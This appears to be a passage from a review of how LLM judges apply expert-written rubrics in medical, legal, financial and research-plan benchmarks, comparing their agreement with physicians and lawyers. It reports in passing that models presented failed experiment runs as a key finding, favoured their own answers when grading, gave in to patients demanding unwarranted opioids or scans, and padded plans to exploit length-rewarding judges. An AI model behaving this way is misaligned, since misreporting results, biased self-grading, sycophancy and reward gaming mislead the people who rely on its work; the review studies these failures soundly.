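The later benchmarks mostly follow the design of HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians, according to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark of the same kind. Each criterion an answer meets adds or subtracts up to 10 points. The answer's score is its total divided by the most it could have earned.

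Suppose a kidney patient asks about cooking with less salt, and the rubric has three invented criteria: the answer warns against potassium-based salt substitutes (+8), asks how advanced the disease is (+5), and recommends such a substitute (−9). An answer that gives only the warning scores 8 of 13 possible points, or 62%. An answer that asks about the disease and then recommends the substitute scores (5 − 9)/13, or −31%.

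The grader, GPT-4.1, sees one criterion at a time and returns a short explanation and a verdict. Under its prompt, which *JHealthBench-L* reprints, it must read each criterion strictly. An answer must meet every part of a criterion, but anything listed after "such as" or "including" is only an example.

To check the grader, OpenAI had physicians apply 34 general criteria, called consensus criteria, to a large set of answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalyses the resulting 60,896 verdicts, which cover 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one answer with one criterion, and most have verdicts from two physicians. GPT-4.1's macro F1 against the physicians was 0.709. OpenAI concluded that the grader agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other, at 55% to 75% in both comparisons. Those percentages are probably also macro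 F1 scores rather than simple agreement rates, because the physicians were unanimous on 77.5% of cases, which is above that range.

The published totals allow a rough check of that conclusion. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met and split on 22.5% of cases. If every case had exactly two physicians, the macro F1 between them would be about 0.68, slightly below the grader's 0.709. The physicians' disagreement does cap the grader's score, as Borgohain and Mariathas argue, but a grader that matched both physicians whenever they agreed, and one of them whenever they split, could reach about 0.86. GPT-4.1 therefore probably also made mistakes on cases where the physicians agreed.

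The check also covers only the consensus criteria, whereas most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study that used HealthBench rubrics to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria (85%) were specific to one conversation. The figure of 0.709 doesn't show whether specific criteria are easier or harder to apply. They may be easier because they name the drug or the dose, or harder because the grader has to recognise a correct statement in different words.

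### Why the physicians disagreed

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the source of the disagreement. Some physicians were harsher than others, but the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the combination of physician, answer and criterion, or from chance. Replacing a few harsh graders or badly worded criteria would therefore not have reduced the disagreement much. The physicians' specialties made no clear difference either, although the researchers had to guess them from the cases each physician graded.

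Missing information did affect how often graders disagreed. In a subset of 8,526 cases, other physicians had labelled the kind of uncertainty in each question. Graders split on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. When the medical evidence itself was uncertain, the rate was almost the same as with no uncertainty, at 13.4%. One possible reason is that an answer can say the evidence is mixed, and physicians can agree that it should. But if a patient asks about bananas without mentioning whether she is on dialysis, physicians may make different assumptions about her health.

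This suggests that fuller questions would reduce disagreement, but only a little, since the type of uncertainty explained 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Much of the rest could be noise. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't distinguish lasting differences of opinion from verdicts that the same physician might have reversed a week later.

### Five tasks and three frontier judges

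An LLM judge that agrees with physicians on one kind of medical answer may not agree with them on another. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) collected 9,217 scores that physicians had given to open-ended answers in seven studies. They then gave eight LLM judges the published rubrics, with no further training. The table shows agreement on five tasks.

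| Task | Physicians with each other | Best frontier judge with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Virtual patients from Healer, the journal's teaching tool | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Real emergency department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| "Landmark" diagnostic cases, scored out of 19 | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
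| "Grey Matters" cases about managing a patient | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The table overstates how well individual judges performed, because it shows only the best judge on each task. No single judge reached the physicians' level on all five tasks. On the landmark cases, Gemini agreed with the physicians on 68% of answers, compared with 30% for GPT-5 and 28% for Claude. A developer choosing a judge by general reputation could easily have picked GPT-5 or Claude.

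The developer could not have fixed the problem by adding the same number of points to every score, because Claude's average score was 17 percentage points below the physicians' on the journal's puzzles but 4 points above theirs on the emergency cases.

Buckley and colleagues responded by training their own judge, PrecepTron. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model small enough for a hospital to run itself, on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. Agreement rose on every task, by 4 to 15 points, and reached or exceeded the physicians' level on three. On the landmark cases, it rose from 46% to 61% after training on 93 scored answers to two cases. Putting scored examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning was unreliable and lowered agreement on the Healer cases from 76% to 67%.

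Raw agreement made the task look easier than it was. When most answers in the training data score well, a judge can learn to give the most common score every time. The researchers therefore rebalanced the examples to include more of the rare scores. Without rebalancing, raw agreement on the Healer cases was about the same, but weighted kappa was 0.51 instead of 0.72. Even with rebalancing, kappa on the emergency cases fell from 0.68 to 0.60 after fine-tuning, although raw agreement rose.

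A judge trained this way also learns the panel's faults. Buckley and colleagues describe a borderline diagnosis that PrecepTron gave full marks, perhaps because the physicians it learned from were lenient.

The rubrics may also have faults. When GPT-5 saw at most the first 40 or so words of a case, it earned at least 80% of the marks on four of five management questions. For 42% of the journal's puzzles, it included the right diagnosis in a list of ten. Some of the management questions contain useful clinical details, which may explain part of this. But the researchers also suspect that the rubrics reward good guesses instead of clinical reasoning. If they do, that is a criteria mismatch, and even a judge that agreed perfectly with the physicians would reproduce it.

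### Strict graders in China and Japan

ClinConsensus has 2,500 cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. Two separate groups of physicians applied the criteria to answers from 11 models, making 82,500 decisions per group. The two groups agreed with a mean macro F1 of 0.772. GPT-5.1, the benchmark's main grader, averaged 0.759 against the two groups, so on this measure it agreed with the physicians nearly as well as they agreed with each other.

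But GPT-5.1 was much stricter, marking 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. This strictness affects scores more than rankings. When Zheng and colleagues rescored the models with a judge they had trained on physicians' decisions, four of the top five stayed in the top five. The trained judge, which had only 8 billion parameters, reached a macro F1 of 0.826. Before training, it scored 0.777, already slightly higher than GPT-5.1.

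A grader's strictness becomes a problem when a score is interpreted on its own. ClinConsensus gives an answer no credit unless it meets at least 10 of the 30 criteria. Zheng and colleagues chose that threshold because answers written by physicians met an average of 10.2 criteria. Other physicians graded those answers, but GPT-5.1 grades the models' answers. It marks criteria as met only about 70% as often as physicians do, so an answer that meets 10 criteria according to physicians might meet only 7 according to GPT-5.1 and receive no credit. The resulting scores are conservative, as Zheng and colleagues say, but they don't show how models compare with the physicians whose answers set the threshold.

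Physicians wrote both the rubric criteria and the answers, yet the answers scored only 34%. The rubrics may therefore describe an ideal answer more than the one a physician would give, although perhaps the physicians wrote briefly and would have added more if asked.

*JHealthBench-L*, which adapts 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan, tested nine graders. All were stricter than the reference, by 0.05 to 0.22 on scores with a maximum of 1. Their macro F1 ranged from 0.795 to 0.851, compared with 0.756 between two physicians.

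The 0.756 and the graders' scores are not directly comparable, so they do not show that every grader was better than a physician. The 0.756 compares one physician with another, while the graders were compared with a reference in which a further review had settled the physicians' disagreements. Against that reference, the two sets of physicians' marks scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than any grader. This comparison unfairly favours the physicians, because the reference came largely from their own marks. A small check on 52 of the original English conversations avoids both problems. In that check, the graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, who scored 0.728 against each other.

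A stronger model didn't make a better grader in Japan either. The best grader was Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, with its reasoning mode off. Turning reasoning on lowered its macro F1 from 0.851 to about 0.82. GPT-6.1-Sol was the strictest of the nine graders and had the lowest agreement.

### Faults in the physicians' own criteria

More than a third of the problems the Japanese team corrected during quality control came from HealthBench's original criteria. For a breastfeeding woman who was taking an antidepressant, one criterion deducted 10 points for advising her to skip or split doses without consulting her psychiatrist, while another awarded 7 points for suggesting split or skipped doses. The two criteria probably came from different physicians, since HealthBench merged their rubrics. A grader that applied both perfectly could have given the same dangerous advice −10 and +7 points. In a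 case of severe chest pain, the criteria took 8 points off an answer for good advice on what to do as the emergency services arrived.

A criterion that is sound in one country can also be wrong in another. The rubric for a question about chest pain from Brazil required Brazilian emergency numbers. After a plain translation into Japanese, none of 54 answers met that criterion. After physicians adapted it to Japan, where the number is 119, 48 of the same 54 answers did. Across all the reworded criteria tested on identical answers, 17.7% of verdicts changed, compared with 7.3% when the grader marked unchanged criteria again. The models' ranking changed much less (Kendall's tau of 0.82), so a developer looking only at the ranking might not have noticed the problem.

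### Giving in, refusing and avoiding the question

An LLM judge can agree closely with physicians on one label and poorly on another, even for the same conversation. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,425 emergency consultations in which a patient kept demanding opioids, antibiotics or a CT scan that guidelines advise against. Nineteen models played the doctor. Three LLM judges then voted on whether the doctor gave in, refused appropriately, refused inappropriately or avoided the question. Two physicians independently labelled 95 of the conversations. The table shows Cohen's kappas.

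| | Two physicians | Judges and physician A | Judges and physician B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave in | 0.936 | 0.957 | 0.936 |
| Refused appropriately | 0.895 | 0.874 | 0.771 |

The LLM judges were as good as the physicians at recognising that a doctor had given in. Judging whether a refusal was appropriate is harder, because the doctor must also address the patient's concern and offer a suitable explanation or alternative. Between the first label and the second, the physicians' agreement with each other fell by 0.04, while the judges' agreement with the physicians fell by 0.08 and 0.17. The second label is therefore especially hard for the judges, though 95 conversations are too few to measure the difference precisely.

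The two physicians said that the doctor had avoided the question in 5 and 10 conversations respectively, but the judges never reached a majority for that label. One of the three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose it seven times, but the other two never did, so Gemini was always outvoted. The judges probably classed most of these conversations as appropriate refusals, a label they gave 53 times, compared with 47 and 42 for the physicians. Peng and colleagues point out that this doesn't affect their main result, which concerns only whether the doctor gave in. However, the same panel couldn't be relied on to identify evasive doctors.

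### Eleven criteria in Rwanda

The criteria so far have mostly been yes-or-no questions, and LLM judges have had more trouble scoring broad qualities on a numerical scale. In *AI Consilium*, a benchmark of second opinions from simulated teams of specialists, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check a judge separately on every criterion. They base this partly on a study from Rwanda, *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026).

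Rwandan community health workers submitted questions about patients, and five models and local clinicians answered them. Six other Rwandan clinicians and five LLM judges then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, such as logical reasoning, possible harm and understanding of the local context. Williams and colleagues counted a judge as equivalent to the six clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its average score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

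Claude Opus 4.1 matched the clinicians on four of the eleven criteria, the most of any single model. MedGemma, a medical model, matched them on three, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. GPT-5 matched them on two according to the results, or one according to the discussion. GPT-5 was too harsh on eight criteria, and Gemini was too lenient on eight. The best weighted average of several judges matched the clinicians on five.

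All the judges failed on demographic bias, giving almost every one of roughly 3,000 answers a perfect score, while the clinicians saw at least some bias. The judges also penalised omissions more than irrelevant material, and Claude and Gemini favoured long answers much more than the clinicians did. But the clinicians tended to score answers by other clinicians higher than the models' answers, so part of the gap may reflect the clinicians' bias and not the judges' mistakes.

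Williams and colleagues contrast their result with HealthBench, whose grader matched physicians on all 34 criteria, and suggest that HealthBench's specific yes-or-no criteria are easier to apply. That is plausible, but the two studies also tested agreement differently. The Rwandan study compares average scores, so a judge could rank every answer correctly and still fail, or score many answers wrongly and still pass. The average weighted kappa on individual answers was 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, and only 0.32 between two clinicians. HealthBench compares the judge's agreement with physicians to the physicians' agreement with each other, and by that standard the judges in the Rwandan study would have looked less bad.

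*AI Consilium* supports the advice to check each criterion, though with very little data. Bokov and colleagues tuned a judge's instructions for one criterion at a time, using scores from 0 to 3 by six physicians. On cases set aside for testing, the judge's average error was 0.50 points for the treatment plan and 0.63 for factual accuracy, but 1.07 for safety and 1.67 for the quality of the final conclusion. A judge that gave every answer 1.5 would have done better on the final conclusion, since it could never be wrong by more than 1.5, though the 1.67 may include penalties for failing to return a score. The averages also appear to come from only six or nine ratings per criterion, so the order of the criteria could easily change with more data.

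The final conclusion was probably difficult to score because a single criterion covers whether it is clear, whether it fits the reference diagnosis and the evidence, and whether it expresses the right amount of doubt. Two physicians could agree on each of these and still disagree about whether the conclusion deserves a 1 or a 2.

### What predicts agreement

Judges agree best with physicians about facts that are visible in the text, such as whether a doctor agreed to order a scan. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 extracted diagnoses from answers and found their position in a list. When an experienced clinician checked the results, every task of this kind had an F1 of at least 0.97. The review *Artificial Authority* also concludes that judges can approximate clinicians' ratings when the task concerns observable properties.

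Agreement falls when judges must decide whether something is good enough, such as whether a refusal is appropriate or a plan is safe. It can be lower still when they compare whole answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists and LLM judges compared answers on broad qualities such as accuracy and clinical utility. The judges mostly agreed with the specialists about the best tool but not about the order of the others. Average rank agreement with the specialists (Kendall's tau) was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which favoured its own answers.

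The medical topic seems to matter less than the form of the question. Treatment plans had one of the smallest errors in *AI Consilium*, but patient management was one of the two tasks on which Buckley's judges fell short of physicians. Physicians agreed with each other on 95% of those management answers, so human disagreement can't fully explain the judges' failures.

Implied content also causes disagreement. In ClinConsensus, the two groups of physicians often disagreed about answers that were broadly plausible but left something unstated, such as when to seek emergency care or which drugs to avoid. If an answer tells a kidney patient to "follow your renal diet", one physician may count this as a warning about potassium, because a renal diet usually limits it, while another may want the answer to mention potassium explicitly.

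Some models seem to write more answers of this kind. The two groups' macro F1 was 0.84 on answers from DeepSeek V3.2, but only 0.72 on those from Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.71 on those from Kimi K2.5. However, different physicians graded different models, which weakens this evidence. The four models with the highest agreement were also the only ones with more than 20 graders from the second group.

Literal reading could explain why LLM judges are strict in some studies and lenient in others. If a criterion requires particular content, a judge that gives no credit for what an answer implies will be stricter than a physician. The same judge may be too lenient when asked whether anything is wrong, because it can overlook a problem that nobody has spelled out, such as an evasive reply or a missing caution. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), for example, four judges were all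 more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians about whether answers handled uncertainty appropriately.

This explanation is incomplete. GPT-5 and Gemini erred in opposite directions on the same Rwandan answers, so part of the bias comes from the individual model. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* found with six open models that the prompt matters too. HealthBench's instruction to fail an answer that misses any part of a criterion would make most graders stricter, and physicians may not apply it as rigidly as models do.

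The kidney clinic could simplify its judge's task by replacing "warns adequately about potassium" with "says not to use salt substitutes that contain potassium chloride". The judge would then check for a specific statement instead of assessing whether a warning was adequate. But the judge would also pass an answer that mentioned the danger once, at the end of a long page that few patients would finish, and the dietitians might not count that as a warning.

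## Law, finance and scientific research plans

Legal briefs and research plans are harder to check against outcomes than many medical diagnoses. A strong brief can lose on bad facts, and nobody knows whether a research plan works until someone carries it out, so developers in these fields rely heavily on rubrics. LLM judges apply legal and financial experts' criteria about as consistently as another expert would. But when 51 lawyers assessed legal work of varying quality, their rubric scores identified the better work much less reliably than their simple preferences did.

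### How 182 professionals wrote PRBench

For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 600 questions about finance and 500 about law. The lawyers all had a law degree, and the finance professionals had a master's degree, the chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. Both groups based the questions on their own work or on what clients ask them.

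Each question has a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria. The expert assigned each criterion one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a weight within that level's range. The weights run from +10 to −10, and the scoring follows HealthBench. A second expert reviewed and edited each rubric.

One finance conversation begins with the user asking how a bank can keep enough liquid assets after government bonds lose value and lenders demand more collateral. The rubric awards 10 points for at least three numerical early warning triggers and 7 points for at least two tactics for timing payments. A judge can check both largely by counting. An answer with three mediocre triggers may therefore get all 10 points while one with two well-chosen triggers gets none, even though a bank's treasurer could reasonably prefer the answer with two.

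### The judge as a second expert

To choose a judge, Akyürek's team took GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 of the questions and had two experts and three candidate judges mark every criterion.

| Grader | Macro F1 with experts | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|---|
| The other expert | 0.813 | 0.589 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.802 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.801 | 0.603 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.765 | 0.535 |

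The team chose o4-mini because it cost less than GPT-4.1 and agreed with the experts about as well.

The two figures for the experts are inconsistent unless the team averaged them in different ways. When two raters give yes-or-no verdicts, macro F1 can't be higher than (1 + kappa) / 2. The reported kappa of 0.589 therefore allows a macro F1 of at most 0.795, but the reported macro F1 is 0.813, which needs a kappa of at least 0.626. o4-mini did slightly better than a second expert if the reported kappa is correct, and slightly worse if the reported macro F1 is correct. The difference is small either way, so the main conclusion still holds that the judge agrees with an expert about as well as another expert does.

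A kappa of 0.6 still means a lot of disagreement. If experts marked half of the criteria as met, the judge would disagree with them on one criterion in five.

The check also provides little evidence that the criteria are the right ones. To test that, the team had independent experts mark each criterion as valid or not, and they approved 93.9%. The experts judged whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant. This is a good way to find bad criteria, but it can easily miss omissions, since the kidney clinic's dietitians could have approved every criterion in a rubric that left out potassium.

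Neither check tests whether a client or senior colleague would prefer the higher-scoring answer. This matters especially in the legal half of the benchmark, where 47% of the questions are written from a non-expert's point of view. A non-expert may want something different from what the lawyer who wrote the rubric expected.

### Lawyers' scores and lawyers' preferences

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected both rubric scores and preferences from 51 practising lawyers. The 30 tasks came from Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, and included drafting counter-arguments to a brief and revising an indemnity clause in a client's favour. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, and other legal experts reviewed it.

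Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to each task at three levels, following instructions that set six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and nuance, to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". For each task, a lawyer either scored one answer from each level against the rubric or compared the three in pairs, but not both. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

| | Rubric scores | Pairwise preferences |
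|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Pairs in the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per assessment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The rank correlations make the difference look larger than it is for any single judgement, because Yang's team calculated them after pooling all the lawyers' judgements on a task. Pooling turns a modest but steady preference for the better answer into an almost perfect ranking. A single lawyer's preference matched the intended order only two times in three, but the rubrics did worse, at little better than chance. On about three quarters of comparisons, two answers of different quality earned the same points on a criterion.

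Lawyers applied the rubrics themselves, so an LLM judge's errors can't explain the result. The most likely explanation is a criteria mismatch, meaning the rubrics left out much of what made one answer better than another. But the mismatch may be specific to this experiment. The rubrics existed before the researchers chose which six qualities to vary, and a rubric that covered depth and nuance might have done better.

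Length is a bigger problem, because the better answers were usually longer and people may prefer long answers. The researchers therefore had lawyers judge 300 pairs in which the weaker answer was now the longer one. They estimate that about 66% of the preferences' advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that share of the advantage would reduce the 66.9% to roughly 56%, close to the rubrics' 54.2%. This correction is harsh, since length may also have helped the rubric scores, and a legal analysis that covers more exceptions is often both longer and better.

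The researchers then gave the same work to GPT-5.4, which also ranked the answers better by comparing them than by scoring them, as did all eight models in a wider test. Its rankings correlated only weakly with the lawyers', at 0.20 with rubrics and 0.38 with comparisons. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini's rankings correlated more strongly with the lawyers' under both methods, at 0.24 and 0.61.

GPT-5.4 also seems to have misapplied rubrics in ways the lawyers didn't. It gave better answers more points, but then cancelled the gain by deducting more points from them. Ignoring all deductions substantially improved its rubric rankings but hardly changed the lawyers' rankings.

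### Dropping the criteria that judges dispute

Some criteria are easier to apply than others, so a developer might get better scores by discarding the difficult ones. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, propose a way to do this without any help from experts. Several LLM judges apply each criterion to a set of answers, and the criterion gets a score:

score = (answers on which all judges agree + 1) / (answers judged + 2)

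At the strictest setting, the developer keeps only criteria that score at least 0.80. A criterion meets this threshold if the judges agree on 9 out of 10 answers, which gives a score of 10/12 = 0.83, but not if they agree on 8, which gives 9/12 = 0.75.

On the legal tasks from JudgmentBench, this filter raised the kappa between the judges' majority verdict and the human labels from 0.604 to 0.743, a large gain for a method that needs no human labels. The gain came from leaving out criteria on which the judges were more likely to be wrong, and no individual verdict became more accurate. On two sets of financial tasks, the same setting discarded more than half of the criteria.

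A smaller rubric is fine if the discarded criteria were badly worded, but not if they were the ones that required the most professional judgement, such as whether an argument would persuade a court. Discarding those would reduce application errors but create a mismatch between the rubric and experts' criteria.

Agreement among LLM judges on legal criteria was also only weakly correlated (0.127) with their accuracy against the human labels. The correlations were much higher in finance, at 0.56 and 0.59, but the reference labels there also came from language models, so those figures don't show whether the judges agree with financial experts. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics can increase agreement among judges without increasing their agreement with people.

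One reason is that judges can make the same mistake. The judges in the legal test gave positive verdicts 55.6% to 62.9% of the time, compared with 47.1% for the human labels, and Chen and colleagues concede that filtering doesn't fully remove this mismatch. The medical graders in HealthBench-style benchmarks mostly erred toward negative verdicts. If the legal labels include criteria that deduct points, the legal judges' tendency toward positive verdicts might also explain GPT-5.4's excessive deductions.

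### Rubrics for research plans

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used language models to write rubrics for scientific research plans. Llama 4 Maverick read a published paper, described the problem its researchers had faced and listed 15 things a good plan for solving it must include. Claude Sonnet 4 cut the list to ten. The team then trained a Qwen model to write research plans, using the plans' rubric scores as rewards.

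Some of the ten rubric items restate requirements from the problem, while others come from the paper's own solution. One problem asked for a system that keeps improving the documentation language models read when they use software tools. An item in its rubric required the system to decide when to stop based on consecutive versions of the documentation. The paper presumably used this rule, but a plan with a different and equally sensible one would lose the point. Machine learning experts approved 84% of the items they checked, so they would object to one or two in a typical rubric.

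The team also compared LLM judges with experts on 100 samples, each judged by three experts. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts' overall preference between two plans 75.3% of the time, for a kappa of 0.44. In the main study, experts preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of the problems, so a judge that always chose that model would have agreed with them about 70% of the time. If the team pooled the three experts' verdicts, the figures may also overstate the judge's agreement with experts, as He and colleagues found with judges of software.

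Kappas on single criteria were lower still, and the judges erred mostly by being too strict. They caught 89% to 98% of the failures that experts found in the plans, but they also rejected many items that the experts accepted.

The scoring rule probably contributes to this. The grader must check the relevant part of a plan against seven general guidelines, such as "no overlooked flaws" and "cost and effort efficient", and an item counts as satisfied only if the grader finds no violation of any of them. If the grader wrongly sees a violation 5% of the time on each guideline, independently, a good item passes all seven checks with a probability of 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, so the grader rejects about 30% of good items. Adding validators in EvalGen had the same effect.

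The table shows what such a judge would do to scores, assuming that it also confirms 95% of real failures.

| Items that experts accept | Judge's score |
|---|---|
| 60% | 44.0% |
| 80% | 57.0% |
| 90% | 63.5% |
| 100% | 70.0% |

With 1,000 items, the judge in the second row would correctly reject 190 of the 200 bad ones but also reject 240 of the 800 good ones, so more than half of its rejections would be mistakes. Its kappa is only 0.45, even though it misses only 10 of the bad ones.

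Taken at face value, these scores are badly misleading, because a plan that fully satisfied the experts would score only 70%. The ranking is still correct, but the gap between a plan at 60% and one at 90% shrinks from 30 points to 19.5, which makes small differences between models harder to detect.

Training can tolerate this kind of strictness better than a benchmark can. Goel's team used a method that compares each plan's reward with those of other plans for the same problem, so a judge that is equally harsh on all of them does little damage. The experts' preference for the trained model's plans is good evidence that the rewards generally favoured better plans, at least in machine learning. For medicine and other sciences, the team reports relative gains of 12% to 22%, but a jury of language models scored those plans using the rubrics.

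Uneven strictness is more dangerous because the model can learn to exploit it. In early runs, the plans became much longer because checklists and LLM judges both tend to reward length. Goel and colleagues therefore set a strict limit on the length of the final plan, but no limit on the reasoning before it.

### Epoch AI's hand grading

The research group Epoch AI graded models' work by hand instead of using LLM judges. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The rubrics set out what Epoch would expect of an employee. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

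*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts a score of 65% as a failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that gave the tested models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A plan or report can meet many of the criteria and still contain one mistake that makes it useless, and the percentage of criteria met doesn't show this.

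Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

The models also rated their own output above better human work. If Epoch had relied on their grades, it might have concluded that they were ready to replace its staff. GPT-5.5 similarly favoured its own answers when judging clinical tools, so this bias isn't limited to Epoch's tasks.

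A model might favour its own work because it recognises its own style, or because it judges by the same standards it worked to. In the October round, Fable 5.1 crammed a chart with information, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one. If the model thought more information made a better chart, it would prefer its own version even without recognising it. Using a judge from another company would help with style recognition but not necessarily with shared standards, because that judge might like crowded charts too.

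## What happens when only the rubric changes

Researchers can measure how much a rubric matters by changing the criteria while keeping the judge fixed. Any change in the judge's agreement with people then comes from the rubric, either because the new criteria are closer to what people want or because they are easier for the judge to apply. In one large test on general questions, human-written rubrics made judges far more accurate than model-written ones did. Rewriting unclear criteria without asking people what they meant did not help, even when it made the judges agree with each other more.

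### Human rubrics against model-written ones

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers from existing benchmarks, on topics such as coding, science and general chat. People had already picked the better answer in each pair. Zhang's team kept only difficult pairs, such as those where the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident.

Nine annotators experienced in evaluating language models wrote the human rubrics. Two of them worked separately on each question without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, usually into four to six yes-or-no criteria. Seven judges then chose between the answers under three conditions. The last column shows the gain, in percentage points, from replacing the judge's own rubric with the human one.

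| Judge | Human rubric | Judge's own rubric | No rubric | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9% | 54.6% | 51.5% | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7% | 56.4% | 52.0% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.3% | 58.0% | 56.4% | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.9% | 57.8% | 38.8% | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4% | 46.7% | 40.2% | 26.7 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2% | 59.3% | 56.9% | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 60.4% | 57.3% | 22.1 |

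The paper describes the gap as 27%, but the figure is in percentage points. The average gain is about 26 points, from 56% to 83%, a relative increase of 47%. Model-written rubrics were not much better than no rubric. Six of the seven judges gained less than 7 points from them.

The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. Without a rubric, two of the judges did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, because many of the pairs were chosen so that the worse answer would look attractive. A poor rubric does less harm when the more impressive answer is also the better one.

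The strongest evidence that the rubrics were at fault comes from a small test in which two people judged 100 of the pairs using both human-written and Gemini-written rubrics. They were right 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% with Gemini's. Gemini was right 83% and 54% of the time, respectively. Switching to Gemini's rubrics lowered accuracy by about 30 points for both the people and Gemini, while replacing the people with Gemini lowered it by only 7 to 9, so on these pairs mismatched criteria did much more harm than mistakes in applying them.

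### What the model-written rubrics missed

Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria generated by five methods with those in the human rubrics. The generated rubrics contained between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. The researchers call the unmatched criteria "hallucinations", which is too harsh, because a criterion counted as unmatched even if it was only much vaguer than the human one. An unmatched criterion could also be a sensible requirement that the annotators had left out.

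The published examples suggest that models tend to treat a request as something that can and should be carried out as written. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3%. The models in the study by Szymanski and colleagues likewise left out the follow-up questions that dietitians wanted.

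Another user wanted code that would translate every possible query from one database language to another. The human rubric required the answer to admit that this was unrealistic, while the model-written one required particular software libraries. Rewarding an attempt to comply is more serious when the chatbot should refuse. Judges were right on only 25% to 39% of the safety pairs with model-written rubrics, because these rubrics rewarded compliance, compared with 89% to 95% with human rubrics.

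More computation did not help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% when it used 4 generated rubrics per question and 46.8% when it used 32. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. Letting the models revise their rubrics made almost no difference either. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two randomly chosen human criteria per question.

One possible reason is that models can write the right criteria but can't pick them out. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) reports that, on legal tasks, model-written rubrics fell short more because models chose poorly among candidate criteria than because they failed to generate good ones. If the same is true of general questions, writing 32 rubrics may well produce the missing criterion, but among many irrelevant ones.

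Past rubrics may help with this choice, as physicians' rubrics did in Dhole's study. *From Cases to Criteria* (2026) describes a method that drafts a rubric from whole past examples, then refines each criterion using related past criteria. Its rubrics were closer to expert-written ones than the rubrics from earlier automatic methods were, on both RubricBench and HealthBench.

Even with human rubrics, about one verdict in six was wrong, partly because judges misapplied the criteria. One rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge identified that an answer didn't supply one, but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. Zhang and colleagues suggest marking such requirements as binding or giving the criteria explicit weights.

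RubricBench has no medical or legal section, so the 26 points may not apply to specialised fields. The HealthBench experiment by Skalnes and colleagues suggests that a model-written rubric might be good enough to detect when a new version of a medical chatbot is worse. But a developer who used the same rubric as a target could raise the score without giving physicians what they wanted.

### Rubrics that don't carry over between models

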